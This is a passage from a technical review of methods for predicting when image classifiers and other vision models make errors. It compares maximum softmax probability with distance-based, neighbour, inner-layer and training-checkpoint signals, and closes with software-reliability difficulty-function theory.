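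Combining the distance with MSP shrank the 5.6-point advantage to about 0.2 points on every network. A photograph that sits well inside its predicted class usually has a high MSP already, so most of the advantage came from information that MSP already contained. This is good evidence for the redundancy view, and it comes from researchers arguing for a second signal. The class comparison still helped on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. Comparing with the whole training set gave smaller gains there, and on ViT-B/16 it made the combined score worse.

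Shin and Kim conclude that a distance can add to MSP only if the detector first removes the main feature directions, because those directions hold the class information that MSP already reflects. Their own results cast doubt on this. When they varied the share of directions removed from none to 90%, the fused AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 on any of the five main networks. On Swin-B, another transformer, CANARY's average gain was 0.0079, yet removing anywhere from none to 512 of the directions changed its score by less than 0.001. Shin and Kim's explanation is that fusion makes the leftover class information harmless. Even so, a nearest-neighbour distance on all the features would apparently do about as well, and the main benefit of removing directions is that the system stores and searches fewer numbers.

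The fusion method may matter more. Unlike Gogulapati's logistic regression, CANARY uses a single weight, chosen for its effect on the ranking, and can rely almost entirely on MSP.

### Gains on shifted images

The main test used five networks, each under 77 shifted conditions. Seventy-five came from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. The other two were ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A. Shin and Kim graded the scores mainly by excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the lowest value possible for that classifier.

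CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 of the 385 conditions. By AUROC it did so in 379, and its largest loss was 0.0002. CANARY is therefore safe to add, but these counts do not measure how much it helps, since a gain of 0.0001 is counted the same as one of 0.03. The conditions are not independent, because 375 of them use damaged copies of the same photographs. CANARY also gives MSP 70% to 95% of the weight, which limits how far it can fall below MSP.

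The gains were larger on natural shifts than on artificial damage. The table lists them in percentage points of AUROC and includes ObjectNet, a separate collection of everyday objects photographed in unusual positions and settings.

| Network | AUROC of MSP on clean images | Weight on MSP | Gain on ImageNet-A | Gain on ImageNet-R | Gain on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
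| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 1.35 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.91 | 1.46 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 1.56 | 2.80 | 1.74 |

CANARY's largest gain over MSP is 2.80 points, for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R. Out of 1,000 pairs of one error and one correct prediction, MSP orders 813 correctly and CANARY 841. For ViT-B/16 on the same images, the figures are 827 and 829.

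### Why the gains grow as MSP gets worse

The gains in the table mostly rise as MSP's AUROC on clean images falls, a pattern Shin and Kim call the headroom law. If the law is reliable, a designer can measure MSP's AUROC on ordinary labelled images to forecast how much CANARY will help after the data change.

The networks in the table differ in architecture as well as in the quality of their MSP, so Shin and Kim also compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same structure and pretraining data but different fine-tuning. On clean data, MSP had an AUROC of 0.878 for the first version and 0.865 for the second, although the second classified slightly more accurately. CANARY's average gain across the 77 shifted conditions was 0.08 points for the first and 0.42 for the second. On ObjectNet, the gain was about zero for the first and 1.04 points for the second.

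This rules out architecture as the explanation for the difference between these two networks. Contrary to Shin and Kim's claim, it does not isolate MSP, because fine-tuning also changes the features, and CANARY's distance may work better on the second set of features. The forecast also seems to depend on the data set. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 had almost the same clean AUROC for MSP as ResNet-50 on ImageNet (0.875 and 0.876), but its average gain on shifted images was 0.45 points, compared with 0.12 for ResNet-50.

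When MSP predicts errors poorly, the fault may also lie in the score, and the logits may still contain the missing information. Cattelan and Silva subtracted the average logit from each logit, divided the results by a measure of their overall size, and used the largest as the confidence score. They used this score, or fell back to plain MSP, for each of the 84 ImageNet classifiers they tested, and error prediction improved considerably for 58. The method required no features or training examples, and although they tuned it only on clean images, the gains carried over to shifted ones.

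Training methods may explain why MSP works poorly on some networks. Label smoothing trains a network to give the labelled class slightly less than all the probability and to spread the rest over the other classes. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) reports that this lowers the largest logit more for predictions that are likely to be correct than for those likely to be wrong, which makes the two harder to separate. Normalizing the logits afterwards recovers lost performance. Shin and Kim compared CANARY with the raw largest logit but not with a normalized one, so normalization might achieve part of CANARY's gain on the weaker networks without measuring atypicality.

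### A 3D vision model with confident failures

The gap between confidence and a second signal is much larger in VGGT, a model that estimates camera positions and a scene's 3D shape from photographs. Srinivasan and Nordström (2026), in *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, tested it on 903 difficult pairs of photographs, such as an aerial and a ground view of the same gate. People had marked matching points in each pair. If the estimated camera positions are right, the match for each point in one photograph must lie on a particular line in the other. Srinivasan and Nordström counted a pair as a failure if the median distance from the points to their lines was more than 50 pixels. VGGT failed on 35% of the pairs.

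They trained a probe, a logistic regression on VGGT's internal features, to predict these failures, and tested it only on scene categories it had not been trained on. The probe had an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.797 for VGGT's confidence in its 3D points. Another classifier, trained on all of VGGT's outputs, reached only 0.777, so combining the outputs did not close the gap.

Srinivasan and Nordström then divided the pairs into four equal groups by confidence. Confidence was informative overall, as the failure rate fell from 64% in the least confident group to 6% in the most confident. Within the groups, it was close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.47, 0.61, 0.64 and 0.57 from least to most confident, while the probe's were 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.82. Of the half of the pairs that the probe ranked safest, 3.8% were failures, compared with 12.4% of the half that confidence ranked safest.

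This is direct evidence that a second signal can predict failures among cases of similar confidence. But VGGT's confidence is an easier baseline to beat than MSP. The test is of VGGT's camera positions, and VGGT gives no confidence for those. Its confidence describes individual points in the scene, whereas MSP is the probability a classifier gives to the label it predicts. Unlike VGGT's confidence, the probe was also trained on labelled failures.

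The size of the gap therefore means little for classifiers, but internal features may still contain evidence of errors that the output does not show. How often they do is uncertain, since output confidence did better for most of the larger language models in *Detection Without Correction*. The VGGT study also gives little support to judging difficulty from the input alone. Probes on the layers that process each photograph separately never exceeded an AUROC of 0.652. Their performance rose sharply only partway through the layers that combine the two views, so the useful evidence concerned how the model related the photographs to each other.

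The probe's success depended on the kind of failure. On landmark photographs from another collection, it predicted rotation errors above 15 degrees with an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.906 for confidence, though there were only 22 such errors. On indoor scenes, most failures came from cameras so close together that the direction between them was hard to estimate. The probe's AUROC for errors above 15 degrees was 0.442 on these scenes, worse than guessing, while confidence scored 0.636. A new probe trained on indoor scenes reached 0.910, so the features did contain the evidence, but the original probe had learned to recognize a different kind of failure.

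### How large a gain has to be

A gain in AUROC has no direct practical value, so it helps to count the errors a system accepts. Shin and Kim report the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over every possible coverage and all 77 shifted conditions. CANARY lowers this share from 155.3 to 153.3 per 1,000 images for EfficientNet-B4, from 96.1 to 95.1 for ConvNeXt-B, and from 98.2 to 98.0 for ViT-B/16.

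Whether two fewer errors per 1,000 images matter depends on the application and what it takes to prevent them. A service that classifies a million images a day would accept about 2,000 fewer errors daily. CANARY adds only about 50 microseconds of computation per image on a desktop graphics card, and its stored training examples take up about 0.6 gigabytes for ViT-B/16. Such a gain could easily be worthwhile for EfficientNet-B4, but a designer using ViT-B/16 could reasonably decide that it does not justify maintaining another component.

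Coverage at a fixed accuracy is often easier to value. Cattelan and Silva tested a ResNet-50 that was 80.8% accurate on clean images and 58.9% accurate at the second of ImageNet-C's five levels of damage. By rejecting doubtful predictions, the system could restore its original accuracy while accepting 52.3% of the images using MSP, or 58.6% using normalized logits. With normalized logits, a person would therefore have about six fewer images to check in every hundred.

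### Whether a user can know in advance

The headroom law is more useful for judging a classifier than for judging the data it will be used on. On ImageNet-A, MSP had an AUROC of 0.554 for ResNet-50, barely better than guessing. CANARY raised it by only 0.25 points, because MSP had performed well on clean images and so kept 95% of the weight, which cannot adapt when confidence becomes less reliable.

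Another score can improve on confidence even where CANARY gains little. On ImageNet-R, a score called fDBD, which estimates how close an image's features are to the boundaries between classes, raised the AUROC for ViT-B/16 from 0.827 to 0.856, while CANARY reached 0.829. Used alone, fDBD beat CANARY on ImageNet-R for all five networks. Across all 385 conditions, however, it matched or beat MSP by AUROC in only 40, and its largest loss was 0.066. There would be good reason to choose fDBD for a system known in advance to receive drawings and sculptures, but without that knowledge MSP would usually have been the better choice.

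Labelled examples of the new data would remove much of this uncertainty. A designer could use them to measure how well confidence ranks errors on that data, and to choose another score or reset CANARY's weight. Without them, the designer has to guess which kind of shift to prepare for.

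## What remains of a hardness measure when the true label is unknown

Most hardness measures require the true label, so a running system has to use the predicted label instead when it scores a new input. The redundancy view implies that the resulting score should contain little information beyond confidence, and this is true of some measures.

Let h(x, y) be a hardness measure that uses the true label y, and let ŷ be the predicted label. The label-free version is h(x, ŷ). The two versions are equal when the classifier is right, because then ŷ = y. They can differ only on misclassified inputs, which are the ones a fault detector has to find. On those inputs, the label-free version usually gives a lower hardness score, because the network scores the predicted label above the true one.

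When the area under the margin (AUM) is computed with the true label at the final checkpoint alone, it is positive for every correct prediction and negative for every error, so it would be a perfect fault detector. If the predicted label replaces the true one, AUM is never negative, and its sign no longer separates errors from correct predictions. A strong correlation between a network's errors and a hardness measure computed with true labels is therefore no evidence that the measure can find errors at run time.

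### Measures that turn into confidence scores

The algebra in this subsection is original to this reference and follows directly from the definitions. Let m be the MSP. With the predicted label, EL2N becomes

$$\lVert p - e_{\hat{y}} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{(1-m)^2 + \sum_{k \neq \hat{y}} p_k^2}$$

For an output of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), EL2N is 1.07 if the second class is true. Computed with the predicted label instead, it is 0.37, the same as if the prediction were correct. With only two classes, if the larger probability is m, the other is 1 − m, so EL2N computed with the predicted label equals √2(1 − m) and ranks inputs exactly as MSP does.

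With more classes, EL2N also depends on how the network spreads the remaining probability. For K classes,

$$(1-m)\sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}} \le \lVert p - e_{\hat{y}} \rVert_2 \le (1-m)\sqrt{2}$$

The lower limit applies when the other classes share the remainder equally, and the upper limit when one class has all of it. Suppose there are ten classes. A photograph with an MSP of 0.90 and all the remainder on one class has an EL2N of 0.141. Another with an MSP of 0.87 and an even remainder has an EL2N of 0.137, so it is safer by EL2N but riskier by MSP. Such reversals are possible only when the two values of 1 − m are within about 34% of each other.

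A designer could instead average over all the possible labels, weighting each by the probability the network gives it. The average of the squared EL2N is then

$$\sum_y p_y \lVert p - e_y \rVert_2^2 = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

which is 0.46 for the same output. Software testers use this quantity under the name DeepGini to pick out inputs that a network probably gets wrong. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) points out that 1 − MSP has the property that motivated DeepGini, a single maximum where all classes are equally likely. Both need only the softmax output.

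The final-checkpoint AUM becomes the logit margin γ. With two classes, MSP is 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), so the two scores again rank inputs in the same order. With more classes the rankings can differ, but Kalita and Singh's AUROCs for the two scores never differed by more than 0.005 on clean images. Like the softmax, the margin does not depend on the overall level of the logits, which Aigrain and Detyniecki found informative.

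Without the true label, instance hardness becomes one minus the average probability that several models give to a substituted label. With one model, that is 1 − MSP. With several, the result depends on which label the designer substitutes. Suppose three models each give 0.90 to a different class and 0.05 to each of the other two. If the designer uses each model's own predicted label, the average probability is 0.90 and the hardness is 0.10, even though the models disagree. If the designer uses the same label for all three, the average is 0.33 and the hardness is 0.67.

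When the common label is the class with the highest average probability, instance hardness is one minus the standard confidence score of a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different starting points. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives the formula for that score. Instance hardness is therefore still a measure of confidence, but using several models can reveal uncertainty that one model's output does not.

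### Measures that keep other information

The remaining measures do not reduce to the final output. The table shows what each becomes with the predicted label.

| Measure | Label-free version | What it needs besides the final output |
|---|---|---|
| k-disagreeing neighbours | Share of neighbours whose label differs from the predicted one | Labelled training examples |
| Distance to the labelled class centre | Distance to the predicted class's centre, as in ShiftGuard | Features and class centres |
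| Prediction depth | Earliest layer whose neighbours have the predicted label | Inner layers and labelled training examples |
| Learning speed | Share of checkpoints that agree with the final prediction | Checkpoints |
| Forgetting events | Number of times the prediction moves away from the final label | Checkpoints |
| AUM over all checkpoints | Average margin of the finally predicted class | Checkpoints |
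| Variance of gradients | Variation in the pixel gradients for the predicted class | Checkpoints and a gradient calculation at each |

### Checking a prediction against labelled neighbours

Neighbour disagreement can still be computed when a new input's true label is unknown, because a running system can keep the labels of its training examples and compare them with the predicted label. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) defines the general task as computing a trust score for a new input from the classifier, the training inputs and their labels. If three of a photograph's five nearest neighbours are dogs and two are cats, the disagreement is 0.6 when the network predicts "cat" and 0.4 when it predicts "dog".

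Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use distances instead of counts. Their Trust Score first discards a share of the training examples in each class, choosing those in the sparsest regions because they may be outliers. It then divides the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class:

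$$\xi(x) = \frac{d(x, \text{nearest other class})}{d(x, \text{predicted class})}$$

If a photograph is 2 units from the nearest cat and 3 from the nearest dog, the prediction "cat" scores 3/2, or 1.5, and "dog" scores 2/3, or 0.67. A score below 1 means a nearest-neighbour classifier would have chosen a different label.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, a high Trust Score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier and a low one means it disagrees. They stress that this does not guarantee that the score detects errors. The score can identify unreasonable predictions, but where classes overlap, a reasonable prediction can still be wrong.

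On five of the UCI data sets, Trust Score beat the confidence of neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. As Jiang and colleagues trained a digit classifier for longer, it became more accurate and Trust Score's advantage over confidence shrank. On larger image collections, including CIFAR-10, Trust Score gave little or no improvement, regardless of which of the network's last layers they used to compute distances. They call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result".

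This pattern fits the redundancy view for accurate image classifiers. The last layers of a well-trained network already place most photographs near others of the same class, so the neighbours mostly duplicate information already in the output. Neighbours can add more on low-dimensional tabular data, where distances are more informative and the classifiers may be weaker.

### Checking a prediction against the inner layers

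If the neighbours at six successive layers vote dog, dog, cat, cat, cat and cat, and the network predicts "cat", the label-free prediction depth is 3. If the votes are instead cat, dog, dog, dog, dog and cat, the depth is only 1, even though most layers disagree with the prediction. Counting all the disagreements would give a better fault signal.

Two tools take roughly this approach. Dissector (2020) trains a small extra classifier on each of several inner layers and checks whether their outputs support the network's answer. SelfChecker, from Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, uses the layers directly. It relies on an earlier finding that a network can reach the right class in an inner layer and then change to a wrong one before the output. SelfChecker works as follows:

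1. For every layer and class, estimate from the training examples how densely that class fills each region of the layer's possible values.
2. For a new input, find the class with the highest density at each layer.
3. Raise a provisional alarm if at least half of a selected set of layers disagree with the output.
4. Use the layers to propose an alternative label, and cancel the alarm if the proposal matches the output. If there was no provisional alarm, raise one when the proposal differs.

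For each predicted class, SelfChecker tries every combination of layers on a labelled validation set and keeps the one with the highest F1. A 16-layer network has 65,535 combinations, and a 20-layer network has more than a million.

Xiao and colleagues compared SelfChecker with Dissector and ConfidNet on ten pairings of a network and an image data set. ConfidNet, published in 2019, is a second model that uses the classifier's features to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true class. The hardness that HP-Net learns to predict is one minus that probability. The table shows averages over the ten pairings.

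| Tool | Errors caught (%) | Correct predictions flagged (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 60.56 | 2.04 | 68.07 |
| ConfidNet | 54.30 | 4.00 | 59.30 |
| Dissector | 60.13 | 7.72 | 57.83 |

SelfChecker's F1 is 8.77 points above ConfidNet's. It catches about as many errors as Dissector, so its lead over that tool comes almost entirely from fewer false alarms. Xiao and colleagues, who developed SelfChecker, ran the tests of ConfidNet and Dissector themselves, but they chose both tools' thresholds to maximize F1 on validation data. They attribute ConfidNet's weaker results to training on the classifier's own training images, few of which the classifier gets wrong.

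The inner layers are much more useful for detecting errors than for correcting them. Replacing the network's answers with SelfChecker's proposed labels raised accuracy by an average of 0.14 percentage points on the ten-class data sets and lowered it by 0.65 points on CIFAR-100.

The comparison does not include MSP. Xiao and colleagues consider MSP unreliable because 75% of one CIFAR-10 network's errors had an MSP above 0.70. That figure shows overconfidence, but MSP can still rank errors well when a network is overconfident. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well* says that confidence scores of this type predict misclassifications very well in practice, despite their theoretical weaknesses.

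A rough comparison across studies favours SelfChecker. Flagging the 1,000 photographs with the lowest maximum softmax probability (MSP) in Gogulapati's test set gives an F1 of 49.8%. SelfChecker scored 60.5% and 65.4% on two CIFAR-10 networks of similar accuracy. But the networks were different, and another threshold might give MSP a somewhat higher F1. Running MSP on SelfChecker's networks would have required almost no extra work.

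### What the 2024 replicability study found

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to reproduce SelfChecker and DeepInfer, which derives conditions on the input that should hold when a prediction is right. They also tested Prophecy, which learns rules for correct and incorrect predictions from the network's internal values. They left out softmax scores because earlier work had called them unreliable, so their study also lacks a comparison with MSP.

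SelfChecker's public files included only one network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 80.45% accuracy. Pinconschi and colleagues measured an F1 of 72.63% on that network, almost the same as the original 72.69%. The 68.07% average that they link to driving scenarios comes from the ten image classifiers. SelfChecker's F1 in the original driving tests was 49.88% for one steering network and 37.25% for another.

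SelfChecker failed on tabular data until Pinconschi and colleagues changed its density calculation. Preparing it for the CIFAR-10 network took 32 minutes and about 40 gigabytes of memory, although the network has only 2.9 million parameters. DeepInfer's results were only partly reproducible because its scripts were inconsistent and some relied on values computed in advance.

Pinconschi and colleagues then used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to compare the tools. It measures the correlation between alarms and errors, and is 1 for perfect alarms and 0 for guessing. They concluded that DeepInfer was best on average, with an MCC of 0.41 on tabular data, compared with 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy. On the image network, SelfChecker scored 0.68 and their modified version of DeepInfer scored 0.62.

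The published counts do not support this ranking. The image network made 1,955 errors, but DeepInfer's row implies 4,401. For all 30 networks, DeepInfer's false alarms and missed errors add up to exactly the network's number of errors, so the table appears to measure the accuracy of the networks instead of DeepInfer's alarms. SelfChecker's results on tabular data have a similar problem. For one bank-marketing network, SelfChecker is reported to have caught 538 errors, although the network made only 202. SelfChecker's reproduced image result is unaffected, since its counts add up to 1,955 errors.

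Tools like Prophecy depend heavily on having errors to learn from. On the image network, Prophecy's MCC was 0.06 when it learned from ordinary training data, where the network was rarely wrong, and 0.50 when it learned from a balanced set of correct and incorrect predictions.

### Inner layers in object detectors

Research on introspection for automated driving has moved towards learning which inner layers to use. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, June 2026) predicts whether an object detector has missed at least one vehicle or person in a camera frame. Its method, Layer Feature Attention, averages the values in each of four blocks of the detector's layers and combines the averages in a small network with learned weights. That network trains on the detector's errors on held-out images.

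Keser and Knoll compared it with one method that uses only the detector's output confidence and another that uses only its last feature layer. The table gives AUROCs for two detectors on two collections of driving images, KITTI and the larger, more varied BDD100K.

| Detector and images | Output confidence | Last layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
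| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

Using four layers was best in every case, but its lead over confidence ranged from 0.007 to 0.107. On BDD100K, the last layer alone did slightly worse than confidence. The most useful layers also changed with the images. With Faster R-CNN, the second block got the largest weight on KITTI and the third on BDD100K. A rule that gives every layer an equal vote could therefore miss much of the evidence.

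These results do not apply directly to MSP. An object that the detector missed has no predicted label and therefore no confidence score, so output confidence predicts misses less well than it predicts wrong labels.

### Disagreement between training checkpoints

Checkpoint measures have had the most direct test against MSP. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, save a network repeatedly during training and run each new input through the saved versions. Let aₜ be 1 if checkpoint t disagrees with the final prediction and 0 if it agrees. The share of checkpoints with aₜ = 0 is the label-free learning speed, but Rabanser and colleagues give later disagreements more importance:

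$$s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_t v_t a_t}{\sum_t a_t} \qquad v_t = 1 - t^{0.05}$$

Here t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, so vₜ falls towards zero. The system accepts an input if its score is above a threshold or if no checkpoint disagrees. The reasoning is that a network's predictions for examples it has learned rarely change late in training, so a late disagreement suggests that a new input is unlike those examples.

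Because the formula averages over the disagreements and ignores how many there are, an input can look riskier than one with more disagreements. With five evenly spaced checkpoints, an input with disagreements at the first three scores 0.049. An input with a disagreement only at the third scores 0.025, and this lower score makes it look riskier. The version in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* avoids this by adding up the disagreements, with larger weights for later ones.

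The test used the same VGG16 networks for both scores. Each cell gives the percentage of test images the system could accept while keeping the error rate at the stated level, first with MSP and then with checkpoint disagreement.

| Images | 2% errors | 1% errors | 0.5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8 / 91.2 | 79.1 / 86.4 | 71.2 / 75.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.6 / 98.5 | 93.5 / 96.3 | 70.0 / 88.1 |
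| Cats & Dogs | 95.1 / 97.7 | 86.9 / 93.1 | 68.4 / 85.7 |

Checkpoint disagreement was better in all nine comparisons, each averaged over five training runs. When the system rejected about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, disagreement caught 73% of the errors and MSP caught 59%. MSP was not unusually weak here, since it caught 60% of the errors when the same share of Gogulapati's test set was rejected. The 18-point gap on SVHN makes the difference look larger than it is, because the error rate changes slowly at that end of the curve. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 0.55% for MSP and 0.38% for disagreement.

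Cats & Dogs has two classes, so MSP, entropy, the logit margin and label-free EL2N all rank its inputs in the same order, and none of them could have produced this gain. The extra information must come from the earlier checkpoints. This is good evidence against the strict redundancy view, even on clean images.

Rabanser and colleagues found that 25 to 50 checkpoints were enough for competitive results, but using them takes more computation because the network must run 25 to 50 times on each new input. An ensemble of several networks might achieve a similar gain, but their main comparison did not include one. Compared with the gain over MSP, the gain was also smaller over methods that change how the network trains. One of these, Self-Adaptive Training, reached 90.3% coverage on CIFAR-10 at a 2% error rate, less than a percentage point behind the checkpoint method.

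*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* also gives an artificial example in which two classes form round clouds of points that gradually move toward each other. Where the clouds overlap, the checkpoints disagree, while the final linear classifier is overconfident. When the clouds are far apart, disagreement and MSP lead to the same decisions. When the clouds coincide completely, every prediction has an even chance of being wrong, so no score can separate the errors from the correct predictions. Disagreement is still a better sign than MSP that the whole task is hopeless.

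### A comparison that would settle the question

The neighbour and checkpoint tests come from separate studies with different classifiers. Rabanser and colleagues discuss prediction depth and variance of gradients as related measures, but include neither in their main comparison. They consider variance of gradients more computationally demanding and less practical than counting disagreements, and note that the paper that proposed it did not examine how accuracy changes with coverage.

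A decisive test would compare neighbour disagreement, prediction depth, checkpoint disagreement and MSP on the same trained classifier and the same new inputs. Rabanser and Papernot explain why the classifier should stay fixed. They divide the gap between a selective classifier and perfect ordering into five parts: unavoidable noise in the labels, the classifier's limited ability to fit the data, poor ranking, chance variation in the sample, and practical problems such as distribution shift. With the classifier and test set fixed, changing the score affects only the ranking, so any difference in results would come from how well each score ranks the inputs.

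The test should also measure how much each score improves error prediction when added to MSP. If scores based on checkpoints help but those based on neighbours and layers don't, the useful information lies in how the network learned. Comparing the checkpoints with an ensemble that uses the same number of network runs would then show whether the training history itself matters or whether any group of slightly different networks would work as well.

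## Whether hardness belongs to the input or to the model

If all classifiers fail on the same inputs, a designer can measure hardness once, with whatever models are available, and use it to flag likely errors by any new classifier. This doesn't work if each classifier fails on different inputs. Instance hardness and other general measures therefore rely on classifiers sharing failures, but hardness predictors such as HP-Net don't, because they learn the weaknesses of a single classifier.

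Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. Voting corrects one team's mistake but fails if most teams make mistakes on the same inputs.

### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered the population of programs that teams might write to a given specification. They defined θ(x) as the share of this population that fails on input x, or the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Later work calls θ the difficulty function. For classifiers, the population might be all the networks that a set of training methods could produce. Population difficulty is then an estimate of θ(x) from a sample of that population. Smith and colleagues, for example, counted how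 many of nine algorithms misclassified each instance.

Suppose a system uses two programs chosen independently from this population. On a fixed input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and the choice of one has no effect on the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs X that the system meets in use gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \left(E[\theta(X)]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta(X))$$

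The second step rearranges the definition of variance. The mean difficulty E[θ(X)] is the average failure rate of one program, so its square is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is the amount by which the actual joint failure rate exceeds this. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so programs from separate teams will almost always fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate.

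Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Neither coin influences the other. Seeing one land tails only makes it more likely that the current condition favours tails, just as one program's failure is evidence that the input is difficult. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the chance that a second program fails once the first has failed:

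$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}) = E[\theta(X)] + \frac{\text{Var}(\theta(X))}{E[\theta(X)]}$$

The variance also shows how much of the failure pattern belongs to the inputs. Let p be the mean difficulty. Across all combinations of program and input, the total variation in failures is p(1 − p), and it splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \text{Var}(\theta(X)) + E[\theta(X)(1-\theta(X))]$$

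Variation in whether a program fails on an input has two parts. The first comes from differences between inputs, and the second from programs that get different results on the same input. The input's share of the variation is the first part divided by the total. This share equals the correlation between the failures of two randomly chosen programs. It is 1 if all programs fail on exactly the same inputs and 0 if all inputs are equally difficult.

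### What perfect knowledge of difficulty could achieve

Suppose that θ(x) is 0.01 for 90% of inputs and 0.5 for the other 10%. The mean failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. If two models failed independently, they would both fail on 0.059² = 0.0035 of inputs. The actual rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, about seven times as high. Once one model has failed, the chance that the other fails on the same input rises from 5.9% to 43%.

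A fault detector that knew θ(x) exactly would flag the hard inputs. For a typical model from this population, 10,000 inputs would divide as follows:

| | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| Hard inputs (flagged) | 500 | 500 |
| Easy inputs (accepted) | 90 | 8,910 |

The detector catches 500 of the 590 errors, or 85%, and its AUROC is about 0.90. But the model classifies half of the flagged inputs correctly. Measuring difficulty better would not help, because the detector already uses the exact θ(x). Whether a given model fails on a given hard input depends on the model. In this population, the inputs account for 39% of the variation in failures.

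The ceiling rises as the models' failures become more alike. If the hard inputs had a difficulty of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the AUROC would be 0.95, nine out of ten flagged inputs would be errors, and the inputs would account for about 80% of the variation.

This ceiling does not apply to a model's own confidence. Two hard inputs with the same θ(x) can get different confidence scores, and if the scores are lower on the 500 that the model gets wrong, confidence can predict errors better than perfect knowledge of difficulty. A hardness predictor trained on that model's errors could too. Confidence can also do much worse, for instance if the model gives hard and easy inputs the same scores. The numbers in the example are invented, so its AUROC of 0.90 cannot be compared with AUROCs measured for real confidence scores.

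Difficulty also affects how many errors escape a detector. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to generative models that write software and check it for flaws. If b(x) is the chance that the builder makes a mistake on x, and t(x) is the chance that the checker misses it, then the share of inputs on which a mistake escapes is

$$E[b(X)\,t(X)] = E[b(X)]\,E[t(X)] + \text{Cov}(b(X), t(X))$$

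provided the two are independent on any given input. The same formula describes a classifier and its fault detector. In the example above, a detector might miss 20% of errors on easy inputs and 60% on hard ones, as a confidence score could if the classifier were overconfident on hard inputs. Multiplying the classifier's average failure rate by the detector's average miss rate predicts that 142 errors will escape per 10,000 inputs. The actual number is 318, because the detector is weakest where the classifier fails most. Flagging every hard input makes the covariance negative and lets through only 90 errors, at the price of 500 false alarms. A difficulty score can therefore be useful alongside confidence even if it ranks errors less well when used alone.

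### How programs fail in practice

In experiments with programs, hardness belonged partly to the input and partly to the program. Littlewood and colleagues describe a test by Knight and Leveson, who collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far too often for their failures to be independent. Even so, voting among three versions was on average about ten times as reliable as a single version, which would have been impossible if all the versions had failed on the same inputs.

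*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats this test with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. On a million inputs, 27 of the programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. The failures were again not independent, but no input caused more than 21 programs to fail. Even on the most difficult input, a warning based on general difficulty would therefore have been a false alarm for more than half of the programs.

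θ(x) is hard to measure for ordinary software because doing so takes many independently written programs. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen measured it in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function* (2004), but Littlewood and colleagues had considered it unlikely that anyone could estimate it for a new project. Classifiers are easier to study, since a researcher can train many on the same data without hiring a team for each. But a small sample gives only a rough estimate. With eight models, the measured difficulty of an input whose true difficulty is 0.5 has a standard error of 0.18.

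### Models built by different methods

The difficulty function depends on how people build the programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, therefore gave each development method its own function. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X))$$

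Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose each method has a difficulty of 0.5 on a tenth of the inputs and 0.01 on the rest, as before, but the two hard tenths do not overlap. Each method's average failure rate is still 0.059, but the joint failure rate drops to 0.0011, less than a third of what it would be if the failures were independent. Difficulty measured on models of type A would also predict the errors of a type B model slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46. A designer should therefore measure difficulty on models that resemble the one in use, and not assume that the result applies to a new architecture.

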